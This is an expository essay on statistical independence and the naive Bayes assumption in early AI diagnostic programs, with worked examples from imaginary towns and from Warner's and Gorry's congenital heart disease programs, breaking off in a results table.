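# The Independence Assumption and the Limits of Probability in Early Artificial Intelligence

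## What is statistical independence, and why does probability seem to need it?

Two events are statistically independent when the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. A fair coin lands heads with probability 1/2, and a fair die shows a six with probability 1/6. If neither result has any bearing on the other, the probability of getting both is 1/12. Much practical work with probabilities relies on this kind of multiplication, which became controversial in the early decades of artificial intelligence (AI). From the 1960s to the 1980s, researchers built programs that diagnosed diseases or weighed evidence in other specialist fields. These included expert systems, which reason from the judgements of human specialists. Many of the programs multiplied probabilities as though the pieces of evidence were independent, and their builders usually did not know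 whether that was true. Critics took this as a reason to distrust probability or to replace it with another way of handling uncertainty.

The dispute rests on a small amount of mathematics, most of it two centuries old or more.

### Probabilities of combinations

"Classical probability" here means the standard calculus, in which every event has a single number between 0 and 1. (The term sometimes refers instead to Laplace's definition of probability by equally likely cases.) Its few rules are that no probability is negative, that something certain has probability 1, and that if two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1.

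These rules say little about how events combine. Suppose that 26% of the people in a town have a fever and 24% have a cough. The share with both could be anything from zero to 24%, and the rules are content with every value in between. To settle the matter one has to count. Here is an imaginary town of 1,000 people, sorted by fever, cough and whether they have a certain disease:

| | Have the disease | Do not have it |
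|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 48 | 36 |
| Fever only | 32 | 144 |
| Cough only | 12 | 144 |
| Neither | 8 | 576 |

Dividing each count by 1,000 gives a joint distribution, a table of the probability of every combination of truth values of a set of events. Charniak (1991) explains in *Bayesian Networks without Tears* that a joint distribution contains all the information there is about the probabilities of those events. We can answer any question about them by adding cells and dividing. For instance, the probability of fever is the sum of four cells, 0.048 + 0.036 + 0.032 + 0.144, or 0.26.

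Division comes in with conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened. For events A and B, where B has a probability above zero,

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B).

In the town, 260 people have a fever and 80 of them have the disease, so the probability of disease given fever is 80/260, or about 31%. This is the posterior probability. The prior probability, before anyone takes a temperature, is 10%. The order of the two events matters, since the probability of fever given disease is 80/100, or 80%.

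### Independence, plain and conditional

Two events A and B are independent when P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B). If B has a probability above zero, this is equivalent to P(A | B) = P(A), which means that learning B happened doesn't change the probability of A. For more than two events, Lucas and van der Gaag's *Introduction to Probability Theory* defines a set as mutually independent only if the product rule holds for every subset, so checking the pairs is not enough. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, any two of the events "first coin heads", "second coin heads" and "coins match" are independent, but all three happen together with probability 1/4, while the product rule would give 1/8.

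Fever and cough in the town are not independent. If they were, 0.26 × 0.24, or about 0.062, of the population would have both, but the actual proportion is 0.084. It is higher because the disease tends to cause both symptoms. In general, symptoms with a common cause occur together more often than they would by chance. Charniak (1983), in *The Bayesian Basis of Common Sense Medical Diagnosis*, gives vomiting and diarrhoea as the obvious example, and calls the assumption that symptoms are independent in the general population "completely unreasonable".

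A weaker assumption has a better chance. Two events are conditionally independent given a third when, once the third is known, learning one says nothing about the other:

P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C).

Of the 100 people in the town who have the disease, 80% have a fever, 60% have a cough, and 48% have both, which is exactly 0.8 × 0.6. Of the 900 without the disease, 20% have a fever, 20% have a cough, and 4% have both, which is again the product. So fever and cough are conditionally independent given the disease, and also given its absence, although they are dependent in the town as a whole. Once a doctor knows whether a patient has the disease, learning that the patient has a fever doesn't change the probability of a cough.

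Conversely, independent events can become dependent once a third is known, as two causes can when someone observes their common effect. In an example from Charniak's 1991 article, a family puts the dog out in the yard when everyone leaves the house, and also when the dog has bowel trouble. The family is out 15% of the time and the dog has bowel trouble 1% of the time, and neither affects the other. Given Charniak's probabilities for the dog being out under each combination of causes, seeing the dog in the yard raises the chance of bowel trouble from 1% to about 2.5%. If the family turns out to be at home, the chance rises further, to about 3.2%. If the family is away, it falls to about 1.1%, because their absence already explains why the dog is out.

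Neither form of independence implies the other, so anyone who assumes "independence" has to say which one they mean. Adams (1976), in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, observed that most researchers on computer diagnosis assumed independence only within each group of patients, and assumed that every patient belonged to exactly one group. Adams added that a few writers had implicitly made the stronger assumption of independence in the whole population.

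### Bayes' theorem in odds form

Diagnosis requires the probability of a disease given the symptoms, but the recorded figure is usually the probability of the symptoms given the disease. Lucas and van der Gaag point out that medical textbooks describe a disease by the signs that a typical patient shows. *The Certainty-Factor Model* (Heckerman, 2016) also gives a reason to prefer figures in this direction. How often a disease produces a symptom is fairly stable, whereas the probability of the disease given the symptom changes with how common that disease and the other possible causes of the symptom are.

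Bayes' theorem turns the one kind of probability into the other. Write H for a hypothesis, such as "this patient has the disease", and E for a piece of evidence. By the definition of conditional probability, P(H and E) equals both P(H | E) × P(E) and P(E | H) × P(H). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(E) gives

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

The same line holds for the negation of H:

P(not H | E) = P(E | not H) × P(not H) / P(E).

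Divide the first equation by the second. P(E), which is often awkward to estimate, cancels, and what remains is

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)] × [P(H) / P(not H)].

The left side of the equation is the odds of the hypothesis H after the evidence, where odds are the probability of a claim divided by the probability of its negation. These odds equal the likelihood ratio (the middle factor) times the prior odds of H (the last factor). The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 favours H, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

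In the town the prior odds of disease are 100 to 900, or 1/9. Fever is four times as common among the ill as among the rest (80% against 20%), so a patient with a fever has odds of 4/9, or a probability of 4/13. This is about 31%, the same answer as by counting. The absence of a symptom is also evidence and has its own ratio, which for the absence of fever is 20% over 80%, or 1/4.

Now let the patient have a cough too. The theorem still applies, with "fever and cough" as a single piece of evidence, but the ratio it calls for is

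P(fever and cough | disease) / P(fever and cough | no disease),

and this needs figures for the two symptoms in combination. Conditional independence removes the need. If the findings are conditionally independent given the disease, the top of the fraction splits into a product, and if they are conditionally independent given no disease, so does the bottom. The ratio for the pair is then the ratio for fever times the ratio for cough. The same step works for any number of findings:

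odds of H given E1, …, En = prior odds × L1 × L2 × … × Ln,

where each L is the likelihood ratio of one finding taken alone. For the patient with both symptoms this gives 1/9 × 4 × 3, or 4/3, which is a probability of 4/7, about 57%. The table agrees, since 48 of the 84 people with both symptoms are ill.

The assumption must include independence given the hypothesis and independence given its negation. Lucas and van der Gaag mention only the first when they state the product rule, but the denominator of each fraction concerns people for whom the hypothesis is false, so Heckerman requires both.

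The formula appeals to programmers because each new finding changes the odds by one multiplication, the order of the findings does not matter, and nothing already computed needs revision. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so a program can make a diagnosis by adding up the weights of the findings for and against it.

### How many numbers?

The joint distribution for the town has eight cells, because each of three events can be true or false and 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The cells must add up to 1, so seven of them determine the eighth. In general, a joint distribution over n yes/no events needs 2^n − 1 numbers. That is 1,023 for ten events, more than a billion for thirty, and about 10^301 for a thousand. For thirty events, a hospital with a million patient records would have data for at most one cell in a thousand.

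No rule of classical probability brings this down. The textbook chapter *Reasoning with Uncertainty*, in *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes the axioms as very weak for just this reason: they put few constraints on the numbers, so almost all of the numbers have to come from somewhere else. Nor would better record-keeping have helped much. In 1983 Charniak remarked that when a patient has fifty or sixty findings, the particular combination is in all likelihood "unique in the history of the universe". (Even a complete table would leave the separate problem of the time it takes to compute with it.)

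If all n events were mutually independent, the list would shrink to n numbers, one for each event. But then the symptoms would be no evidence for the disease. Conditional independence is a weaker assumption: the symptoms are independent of one another once it is known whether the patient has the disease, but each can still depend on the disease. With one yes/no hypothesis and n findings, the calculation requires the prior probability of the hypothesis and the probability of each finding if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. That is 2n + 1 numbers, or 2,001 for a thousand findings. The town example has two findings and so requires five numbers: 10% for the disease, 80% for fever with the disease and 20% without it, and 60% for cough with the disease and 20% without it. All eight cells of the table can be calculated from these five by multiplication.

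This method, called simple Bayes, applies Bayes' theorem as if all findings were conditionally independent given each hypothesis. It is also known as naive Bayes or idiot's Bayes. When there are several diseases to tell apart, it usually also assumes that the hypotheses are exclusive and exhaustive, meaning that exactly one of them is true. Without that second assumption, a patient might have any subset of the diseases, and twenty diseases would yield over a million possible diagnoses. With it, the program multiplies the prior probability of each disease by the probabilities of the observed findings given that disease, then scales the twenty results so that they add up to 1. According to Lucas and van der Gaag, m findings and n diseases require m × n conditional probabilities and n − 1 priors. For fifty findings and twenty diseases, this comes to 1,019 numbers. If the findings may depend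 on one another in any way, the same problem requires more than 2 × 10^16.

### Why separate updates do not fix the joint one

A specialist may be able to say how likely the disease is given fever, and how likely it is given cough. But no formula can combine these two answers into the probability given both symptoms without assuming something about how the symptoms are related. A second imaginary town is enough to prove this.

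| | Have the disease | Do not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Fever and cough | 48 | 180 |
| Fever only | 32 | 0 |
| Cough only | 12 | 0 |
| Neither | 8 | 720 |

In the second town, too, 100 people in 1,000 are ill, and the column for the ill is the same. Fever again occurs in 260 people, 80 of them ill, and cough in 240 people, 60 of them ill. So in both towns the probability of disease is 31% given fever and 25% given cough. But in the second town a cold is going round that always causes fever and cough together, and everyone without the disease who has one symptom also has the other. Of the 228 people with both symptoms, 48 are ill, so the probability of disease given both is 21%, compared with 57% in the first town.

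The second figure is lower than the probability given either symptom alone. Each symptom by itself is evidence for the disease, but in the second town, once the fever is known, the cough is evidence against it. Without an independence assumption, the second likelihood ratio must be the probability of the cough among ill people *with a fever* divided by its probability among other people *with a fever*. In the first town this is 60% over 20%, or 3, the same as for the cough alone. In the second it is 60% over 100%, or 0.6. A program using simple Bayes would multiply by 3 in both towns, which is correct only in the first.

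The two towns share more than the proof requires, including the prior probability of the disease and the probability of each symptom among the ill and among the well. Even so, moving people between cells can make the probability of illness given both symptoms as low as 18% or as high as 100%. If only the probabilities of illness given each symptom separately are fixed, the range is wider still. Pollock's *Joint Probabilities* describes two imperfect sensors, each with a known reliability, watching for some remote event. One would expect the event to be more probable if both give a positive reading than if only one does, but the probability calculus allows any value from 0 to 1. In the case of symptoms, the probability is 0 if everybody with exactly one symptom is ill and everybody with both is well. Each symptom alone can then make illness very likely, even though the two together rule it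 out.

The missing information has to come either from data about combinations or from an assumption that makes such data unnecessary. In the 1970s the data were mostly unavailable. Adams called this the main practical obstacle to using Bayes' theorem in medicine and described the independence assumption as an attempt to get round it, adding that it was often unclear how seriously the approximation affected the results. Even with the assumption, Adams thought, most realistic applications needed an unmanageable number of estimates. By 1983 this complaint had become a standard argument against probability. As Charniak summarised it, before disputing part of it, the method in its pure form needs an impossible number of parameters, and the only way to avoid this is to impose "absurd" assumptions of independence. Assuming independence let a builder replace a table that nobody could fill in with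 a short list of numbers, but the list was correct only if certain independences held, and usually nobody had checked whether they did.

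## Can anyone know in advance that events are independent?

The builders of early diagnostic programs could have defended their independence assumptions by checking them against data or by giving a reason to expect them to hold. Both are harder than they look, partly because an independence assumption contains many separate claims.

### One assumption, many equations

Two events are independent if they satisfy one equation, the product rule. Three events must satisfy four equations, one for each pair and one for all three together. In general, n events are mutually independent if the product rule holds for every subset of two or more. There are 2^n − n − 1 such subsets, because the 2^n total includes the empty set and n subsets with a single event. That is 1,013 equations for ten events and more than a billion for thirty.

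Checking that every pair of events is independent does not show that the whole set is. In the two-coin example from the previous section, which textbooks credit to the mathematician Sergei Bernstein, the three events satisfy the independence equation for every pair but not for the triple, because any two of them determine whether the third occurs.

The same construction works with more events. Nine fair coins give ten events: "this coin lands heads" for each coin, and "the number of heads is even". Any nine of these events are mutually independent, so 1,012 of the 1,013 equations required for all ten to be independent hold. The last equation fails because nine is odd, so the ten events can never all happen, whereas the product rule gives them a probability of 1 in 1,024.

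Independence among n events requires 2^n − n − 1 equations to hold. This is also the number of probabilities the builder does not have to estimate, because independence cuts the joint distribution from 2^n − 1 numbers to n. In effect, the builder replaces each missing number with a claim about the world. Simple Bayes makes twice as many claims, because the findings must be independent both among people with the disease and among people without it. With ten findings, that is 2,026 equations.

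The number of equations overstates the difficulty when we know how the events are produced. If ten coins are tossed separately, that one fact supports all 1,013 equations, so nobody needs to verify each of them. Someone who doesn't have such a fact must test the equations against data.

### How much data a check needs

Suppose two findings each occur in 1% of patients with some disease. If the findings are independent among those patients, one patient in 10,000 has both. If the true figure is two in 10,000, a program that multiplies the two rates will underestimate the probability of the pair among those patients by half, and its odds for the disease will be half what they should be.

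Among 10,000 patients, an investigator should find about one with both findings if they are independent and about two if they occur together at twice that rate. Counts this small vary too much to tell the two cases apart. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5%, the investigator would have to see at least four such patients before declaring the findings dependent, and would then detect a real doubling only about one time in seven. With 100,000 patients, the expected counts are 10 and 20. Declaring dependence at 16 or more gives a false alarm risk of just under 5% and a risk of missing a real doubling of about 16%. Those error rates are tolerable, but if one person in a thousand has the disease, the test requires every case in a population of 100 million.

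Common findings are much easier to check. If each occurs in 30% of patients, about a hundred patients are enough to detect that two findings occur together twice as often as independence predicts. But larger combinations soon become rare, and ten independent findings of this kind occur together in only about one patient in 170,000. Independence is also an exact equality, so a test that detects no dependence cannot rule out departures too small for it to detect.

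Testing for independence takes still more data when the records must first be divided into groups. In *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, Canonne, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) consider two yes/no variables, such as treatment and response, compared within each of n groups of patients. They worked out how many records any method needs to distinguish conditional independence from a departure of a given size, with a two-thirds chance of being right. For large n, this number grows in proportion to n^(6/7), slightly more slowly than the number of groups. But dividing patients by k yes/no variables produces 2^k groups, so each further variable multiplies the number of records needed by about 1.8, and ten further variables multiply it by about 380. The obstacle is groups with few records, because the method of Canonne and colleagues can use a group only if it contains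 at least four. A recent survey, *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), describes the same loss of power in most tests now in use.

### When the third variable is continuous

Grouping fails altogether if the investigator wants to condition on a continuous quantity, such as the exact concentration of a substance in the blood, because no two patients share a value. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2018) proves a limit on any test in this setting. Suppose an investigator has n independent observations of numerical quantities X, Y and Z, which have a joint probability density, and wants to test whether X and Y are conditionally independent given Z. Suppose also that the test has a probability of at most α, say 5%, of wrongly reporting dependence, for every distribution that has a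 density and makes X and Y conditionally independent given Z. Then the test also has a probability of at most α of correctly reporting dependence, for every distribution that has a density and makes X and Y dependent given Z.

Such a test is no better than ignoring the data and reporting dependence at random 5% of the time. The theorem holds for every sample size and every test, including tests that use random numbers, even if all three quantities lie within fixed limits.

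Conditional independence is hard to test when the conditioning variable is continuous, because that variable can hold information in digits too fine to measure. He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, illustrate this with a random number C and the digit in its thirtieth decimal place. A and B each equal that digit plus separate random noise. To anyone who measures C with ordinary precision, A and B are correlated and C looks irrelevant. But the exact value of C reveals the digit, which leaves only the separate noise, so A and B are conditionally independent given C. Shah and Peters construct a similar case for any test and any distribution in which X and Y are dependent given Z. They store a copy of X so far down in the digits of Z that the test's results stay almost the same. X and Y are now conditionally independent given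 Z, so a test that often reported dependence in the original case will often report it falsely in the altered one.

The theorem requires Z to be continuous, but not X or Y. If Z takes just two values, the investigator can test each group separately. Independence without a third variable is also testable, because the investigator can compare the real records with ones in which the values of X have been shuffled to break any link with Y. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* (2026) lists several assumptions in current use that also help, including a known form for the whole distribution, a known distribution of X given Z, and distributions of X and Y that change smoothly with Z. Smoothness excludes cases where a tiny change in Z, such as in its thirtieth decimal place, sharply changes the distribution of X or Y. Shah and Peters conclude that choosing a suitable test requires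 knowledge of the subject as well as data.

Most practical tests offer a weaker guarantee than the theorem requires. They guarantee only that, for each distribution, the false alarm rate will eventually settle at or below α as data accumulate. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, proved that no test of this kind can eventually detect every dependence either. For any such test, there are dependent distributions for which the long-run chance of detection stays barely above α. But Sutherland also constructed a test that eventually detects any dependence above a chosen strength, which is much better than Shah and Peters's theorem allows under the stricter requirement.

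The theorem is irrelevant to a program with yes/no diseases and findings, where the obstacle is getting data on enough patients. The theorem matters when a diagnosis depends on measurements. Rounding a measurement to "high" or "normal" makes a test possible but changes the question, since two findings can be independent given the exact value and dependent within a broad band. He and colleagues also doubt that the theorem explains why tests so often fail in practice. They trace the false alarms in one popular family of tests to errors in estimating how A and B each vary with C.

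### Reports that share a source

Dependence often comes from a common source that nobody has noticed. Henrion (1986), in *Should we use Probability in Uncertain Inference Systems*, gives the example of someone who hears on the radio that the release of radioactive material from the Chernobyl nuclear power plant accident may already have killed several thousand people. The listener gives this little credence at first, but believes it more strongly as similar reports appear on other stations, on television and in the newspapers. A couple of days later, the listener's belief falls sharply on learning that all the reports repeated one wire-service story, which was based on a single unconfirmed telephone interview from Moscow.

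Henrion gives no figures, but invented ones show the size of the error. Suppose the claim has a prior probability of 10%, or odds of 1/9, and each outlet carries the report with probability 90% if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. Each report then has a likelihood ratio of 9, so one report raises the odds to 1, or a probability of 50%. If three reports are independent given the truth or falsehood of the claim, the odds are 1/9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 81, and the probability is about 99%. If all three repeat one source, the second and third were bound to appear once the first did, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

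A careful listener might be unsure whether the outlets share a source. The uncertainty can go into the calculation by averaging the two cases, weighted by how probable each is:

| Probability of a shared source | Odds after three reports | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 81 | 99% |
| 1% | 41 | 98% |
| 10% | 7.6 | 88% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 64% |
| 100% | 1 | 50% |

If the claim is false, the chance that three separate outlets all get it wrong is one in 1,000, but the chance that a single shared source gets it wrong is one in ten. Even a 1% suspicion that the outlets share a source therefore roughly halves the odds that the claim is true. With any stronger suspicion, a shared mistake becomes the more likely way for all the reports to be wrong. Multiplying likelihood ratios can produce near-certainty about the claim only for someone who is already nearly certain that the reports are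 independent.

Henrion thought that most people could reason intuitively about the Chernobyl reports, but that none of the better-known schemes for expert systems could. Each scheme's formulas included a fixed assumption about dependence, so it could not treat reports from separate sources differently from reports that repeated the same source.

Whether a common source matters also depends on what the program conditions on. In an example Heckerman uses, Mr Holmes gets a telephone call from a neighbour who has heard his burglar alarm, and considers calling a second neighbour to check. The two neighbours' reports are not conditionally independent given a burglary. One report still makes the other more likely, because both neighbours are responding to the alarm and a burglary does not always set it off. If the program conditions on the alarm instead, the reports may well be independent. A program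 with no entry for the alarm therefore has to either treat dependent reports as independent or use figures for the two in combination.

Similar problems were common in the expert systems of the time. In *INFERNO*, which reviews existing systems and proposes a new one, Quinlan (1982) points out that two pieces of evidence may rest on some of the same facts. Quinlan says this was usual in the networks of rules that people actually built, and quotes the medical-computing researchers Szolovits and Pauker, who reported that conditional independence is "usually false".

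### Grounds for believing it anyway

It is still possible to know in advance that events are independent. Engineers assume independence whenever they install a spare. If each of two pumps breaks down on one day in 1,000, and the breakdowns are independent, both will break down on the same day once in a million days. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* describes independence as generally accepted for hardware that fails through physical wear. Keeping the pumps apart supports the assumption by removing shared causes of failure, such as a leak that would damage both, but it can't remove a flaw in their shared design.

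The limit is clearer in computer programs, because they do not wear out and nearly all their faults are design faults. Some engineers proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote, on the assumption that the versions would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested this with 27 separately written versions of one program. According to University of Washington course notes on the experiment, the assumption is probably false, because separate teams often make similar errors when they work from the same specification. Extra versions may still help, but not by as much as multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

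The sample-size problem is severe when failures are rare. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 runs and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 100 million. If they share a mistake that makes both fail once in a million runs, joint failures become about a hundred times as frequent, but finding the mistake would take millions of runs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence for failures this rare, and that the arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

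Separation can also be partial. Claveau describes two experiments that measured the speed of neutrinos, a kind of subatomic particle. One had suggested that neutrinos travel faster than light. The experiments used different detectors but the same beam from the CERN laboratory, so a second measurement could guard against a fault in the first detector but not against a problem with the beam.

Randomisation gives a stronger guarantee. If a coin toss decides which patients receive a treatment, the treatment is independent of everything about the patients that was settled beforehand, including characteristics that nobody thought to record. Randomisation also avoids the limit set by Shah and Peters's theorem, because the experimenter knows the distribution of the treatment given any earlier measurement, and Shah and Peters note that conditional independence is then testable. But this works only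 for what an experimenter can assign, and nobody can assign fevers and coughs. Choosing patients at random makes one patient's record independent of the next patient's, but it does not make the findings within a record independent of one another.

For symptoms, the best basis for assuming independence is usually causal knowledge. If neither of two findings influences the other, and a disease is their only common cause, we have good reason to expect them to be independent once we know whether the patient has the disease. One such causal claim can support all the equations at once, as separate tossing does for coins. But making it requires knowing that the findings have no other common cause, such as a second infection, the patient's age or a shared laboratory error.

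Judging independence also requires attention to how the records were collected. Suppose that two conditions each affect 10% of a population independently, and that a hospital admits everyone with at least one of them and nobody else. About 53% of the hospital's patients have the first condition, but only 10% of those with the second condition do. The hospital's records therefore show a strong dependence that does not exist in the population. Investigators also cannot always learn the causes from data, because many methods for doing so rely on tests of conditional independence. *On Different Notions of Redundancy in Conditional-Independence-Based Discovery of Graphical Models* (2025) warns that a single wrong test result can change the inferred causal structure arbitrarily.

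Subjective Bayesians reject the demand for proof that events are independent. In their view, which Henrion shares, a probability is a person's degree of belief given what that person currently knows. Calling two events independent then means that learning about one would not change the person's belief about the other. A person can make this judgement without first discovering a fact about the world. Henrion cites the computer scientist Judea Pearl's view that people find it relatively easy to judge whether two things are directly related, even when they would struggle to give exact probabilities.

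This reply answers the objection that nobody may assume independence until someone has established it. The Chernobyl listener who had no reason to suspect a common source was not irrational to assume independence, and could revise that judgement on learning about the wire story. But a reasonable judgement can still lead to bad predictions. Someone who treats the three reports as independent and bets at odds of 81 to 1 may be consistent, yet will lose money over many such cases if news outlets often copy one another. A patient who relies on a diagnostic program faces a similar risk, because the program's accuracy depends on how symptoms actually occur together.

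The reply also assumes that somebody has judged whether the events are independent. A doctor who supplies a likelihood ratio for each symptom has not said how the symptoms are related, but the formula treats them as independent. Quinlan complained in 1982 that the systems of the day relied on such assumptions but gave users no way to state which propositions they knew to be independent.

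## What did the first diagnostic programs assume, and how well did they do?

The first diagnostic programs applied simple Bayes to small areas of medicine. They made its two usual assumptions, that each patient has only one disease and that findings are conditionally independent given the disease. In trials, some of the programs did as well as experienced doctors or better. But a program can pick the right disease and still give it a badly wrong probability, and there are signs of this in the early results.

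### Congenital heart disease

The physician Homer Warner and his colleagues built the earliest of these programs at a hospital in Salt Lake City. In *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis*, Warner, Toronto and colleagues (1961) applied it to congenital heart disease, or heart defects present from birth. They chose this field partly because surgery, or measurements taken through a thin tube passed into the heart, could later show the true diagnosis.

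The program had 33 hypotheses: 32 heart conditions and a normal heart. A doctor examined the patient and ticked findings on a checklist of 50, which included age group, complaints, heart murmurs and electrocardiogram readings. The computer then printed every condition with a probability above 1%.

The program needed the percentage of patients with each condition who show each finding, a total of 1,650 figures. Warner and colleagues took them from published studies and from the records of 1,035 patients referred to their laboratory. For rare defects, they estimated the figures from how the defect affects the body. They could hardly have avoided this, because several conditions each made up only 0.1% of referrals, or about one patient. The prior probabilities also came from these referrals, so they applied only to patients like those the laboratory saw.

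Warner and colleagues relaxed the one-disease assumption by listing some combinations of defects as separate conditions. For example, a hole between the heart's upper chambers was one hypothesis, and the same hole with a narrowed outlet to the lungs was another.

They also stated the independence assumption openly. They counted two findings as independent if the findings occurred together only because some diseases produce both, not because one directly causes the other. This test is too weak because it overlooks other shared causes. For example, a patient with a severe form of a defect is more likely to be both breathless and tired than a patient with a mild form, even if neither symptom causes the other.

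The program made exceptions for findings that were plainly dependent. A patient can belong to only one age group, so the program used the figure for that group and ignored the other two. Clubbing, a swelling of the fingertips, occurred in the same patients as severe cyanosis, a blue colour of the skin. Warner and colleagues therefore made clubbing part of the definition of severe cyanosis, and warned that listing two such findings separately would overestimate the probability of the diseases that cause them.

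### One diagnosis, step by step

Warner and colleagues illustrated the calculation with two diseases, here called A and B, and three findings. Disease A occurs in 23% of patients and disease B in 77%. The first finding occurs in 10% of patients with A and 80% of those with B, the second in 70% and 20%, and the third in 60% and 50%. The patient in the example has the first and third findings but not the second.

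| | Disease A | Disease B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| First finding present | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Second finding absent | 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Third finding present | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Product of the column | 0.00414 | 0.2464 |
| Product divided by the sum of both products | 1.7% | 98.3% |

The scaling in the last row relies on the one-disease assumption, and the multiplication within each column relies on the independence assumption.

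Counting the same finding more than once distorts the answer. Suppose another patient in the example has all three findings. The products are 0.00966 for A and 0.0616 for B, so the probability of A is 14%. Now suppose the checklist contains the second finding under two names, and doctors always tick both boxes or neither. The extra tick multiplies A's product by 0.7 and B's by 0.2, which raises the probability of A to 35%. A third name raises it to 66% and makes A the leading diagnosis, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient.

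The real checklist had overlaps of this kind among its entries for heart murmurs, which supports Szolovits and Pauker's 1978 judgment that conditional independence is "usually false". Doctors grade murmurs by loudness from 1 to 6. A murmur that can be felt through the chest wall has a "thrill", and by definition it is grade 4 or above. The checklist had boxes for murmurs with a thrill and a separate box for any murmur louder than grade 3. *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Toronto, Veasy and Warner, 1963) includes a sample case in which the doctor had ticked both. The program multiplied in a probability for each tick, although the loudness tick added almost no information once the thrill was recorded.

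Findings also overlapped in a patient whom Warner and colleagues used to show the value of counting absent findings. This patient tired easily and had orthopnoea, which is breathlessness when lying flat. Using only the findings that were present, the program gave a 61% probability of tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of heart defects. When it also counted absent findings, it gave an 83% probability of isolated pulmonary stenosis, a narrowing of the outlet to the lungs, and surgery confirmed this diagnosis. Without the orthopnoea, the probability of isolated pulmonary stenosis would have been 97%.

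But the checklist also had a box for breathlessness, which was left unticked for this patient, so the program treated breathlessness as absent even though the patient was breathless when lying down. By the program's figures, 50% of patients with isolated pulmonary stenosis are not breathless, compared with 25% of those with tetralogy. The double counting happened to help in this case, because the empty box doubled the odds of the correct diagnosis relative to tetralogy.

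Warner and colleagues argued that testing the program tested its percentages, not its equation, because the equation followed from the definition of conditional probability. They wrote that the calculated probabilities would be correct if the percentages were correct and the observations accurate. But the findings must also be conditionally independent, as the two imaginary towns in the first section show.

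### The program against the doctors

In the first 36 cases, the program's leading diagnosis was right at least as often as those of three experienced cardiologists who had the same information. Toronto and colleagues then ran a larger comparison, in which three doctors made 202 examinations of 74 patients. Each doctor wrote down possible diagnoses and their probabilities, and the program worked from that doctor's findings.

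| Doctor | Examinations | Gave the right diagnosis at least 1%: doctor / program | Average probability of the right diagnosis: doctor / program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's heart specialist | 56 | 95% / 89% | 76% / 73% |
| Clinical physiologist | 72 | 96% / 93% | 63% / 67% |
| Third-year resident | 74 | 76% / 88% | 48% / 50% |

Overall, the program gave the right diagnosis a probability of at least 1% in 90% of examinations, compared with 88% for the doctors. *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Warner, Toronto and Veasy, 1964) likewise reported that the program was as accurate as an experienced specialist.

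To some extent, the study compared the two more experienced doctors with a calculation based on their own beliefs. Their initials match those of Toronto and Veasy, who had helped choose the program's percentages. The program's probabilities also correlated much more strongly with theirs (0.64 and 0.73) than with the resident's (0.19).

A 1% threshold is also a very lenient test of accuracy, but it is useful for checking the stated probabilities. In the six results that Toronto and colleagues printed, the conditions left off the list had a combined probability of only 1% or 2%. If those six were typical and the probabilities were accurate, the right diagnosis should have been missing from the list in about three of the 202 examinations, but it was missing in about 20. The program was therefore overconfident, and so were the doctors, who omitted the right diagnosis slightly more often.

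Dependent findings, wrong percentages, or mistakes in examining the patient would each produce this kind of overconfidence. Toronto and colleagues blamed the last two, but the study could not separate the three causes.

### Choosing the next test

Warner's program ran only after the doctor had completed the whole checklist. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) described a program that requested one test at a time. After each result, it updated the probabilities with Bayes' theorem. It then compared the cost of another test with the risk of a wrong diagnosis, and stopped when it estimated that no remaining test was worth its cost.

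Gorry and Barnett applied the method to congenital heart disease, and Gorry also tried it on bone tumours. For heart disease, Gorry used a revised version of Warner's figures, with 35 hypotheses and 57 findings. The tumour problem had nine hypotheses. The program agreed with the pathologist in ten of 12 real tumour cases. It needed about 17 tests per patient, compared with about 30 when it used every available result.

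The program had partial remedies for both assumptions. A user could group related findings and give the group its own probability, but the program still treated findings outside a group as independent. For patients with more than one problem, the program could split the findings into sets and diagnose each set separately. Gorry's example was a patient with tuberculosis who also had a sore ankle. A sore ankle is not a sign of tuberculosis, so the program gave it a probability of zero in that disease. Without the split, multiplying by that zero would have ruled tuberculosis out.

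Gorry tested the program on nine heart patients whose records Warner supplied. The program began with the results of seven tests and chose about six more on average. Gorry also ran it with the results of all 33 tests. Each patient's leading diagnosis was the same in both runs, and the table shows the probability the program assigned to it.

| Patient | Leading diagnosis | Probability after selected tests | Probability after all tests |
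|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong | 69% | 91% |
| 2 | wrong | 62% | 84% |
| 3 | wrong | 96% | 100% |
| 4 | wrong | 67% | 41% |
| 5 | wrong | 92% | 94% |
| 6 | right | 98% | 98% |
| 7 | right | 86% | 47% |
| 8 | right | 89% | 87% |
| 9 | wrong | 77% | 70% |

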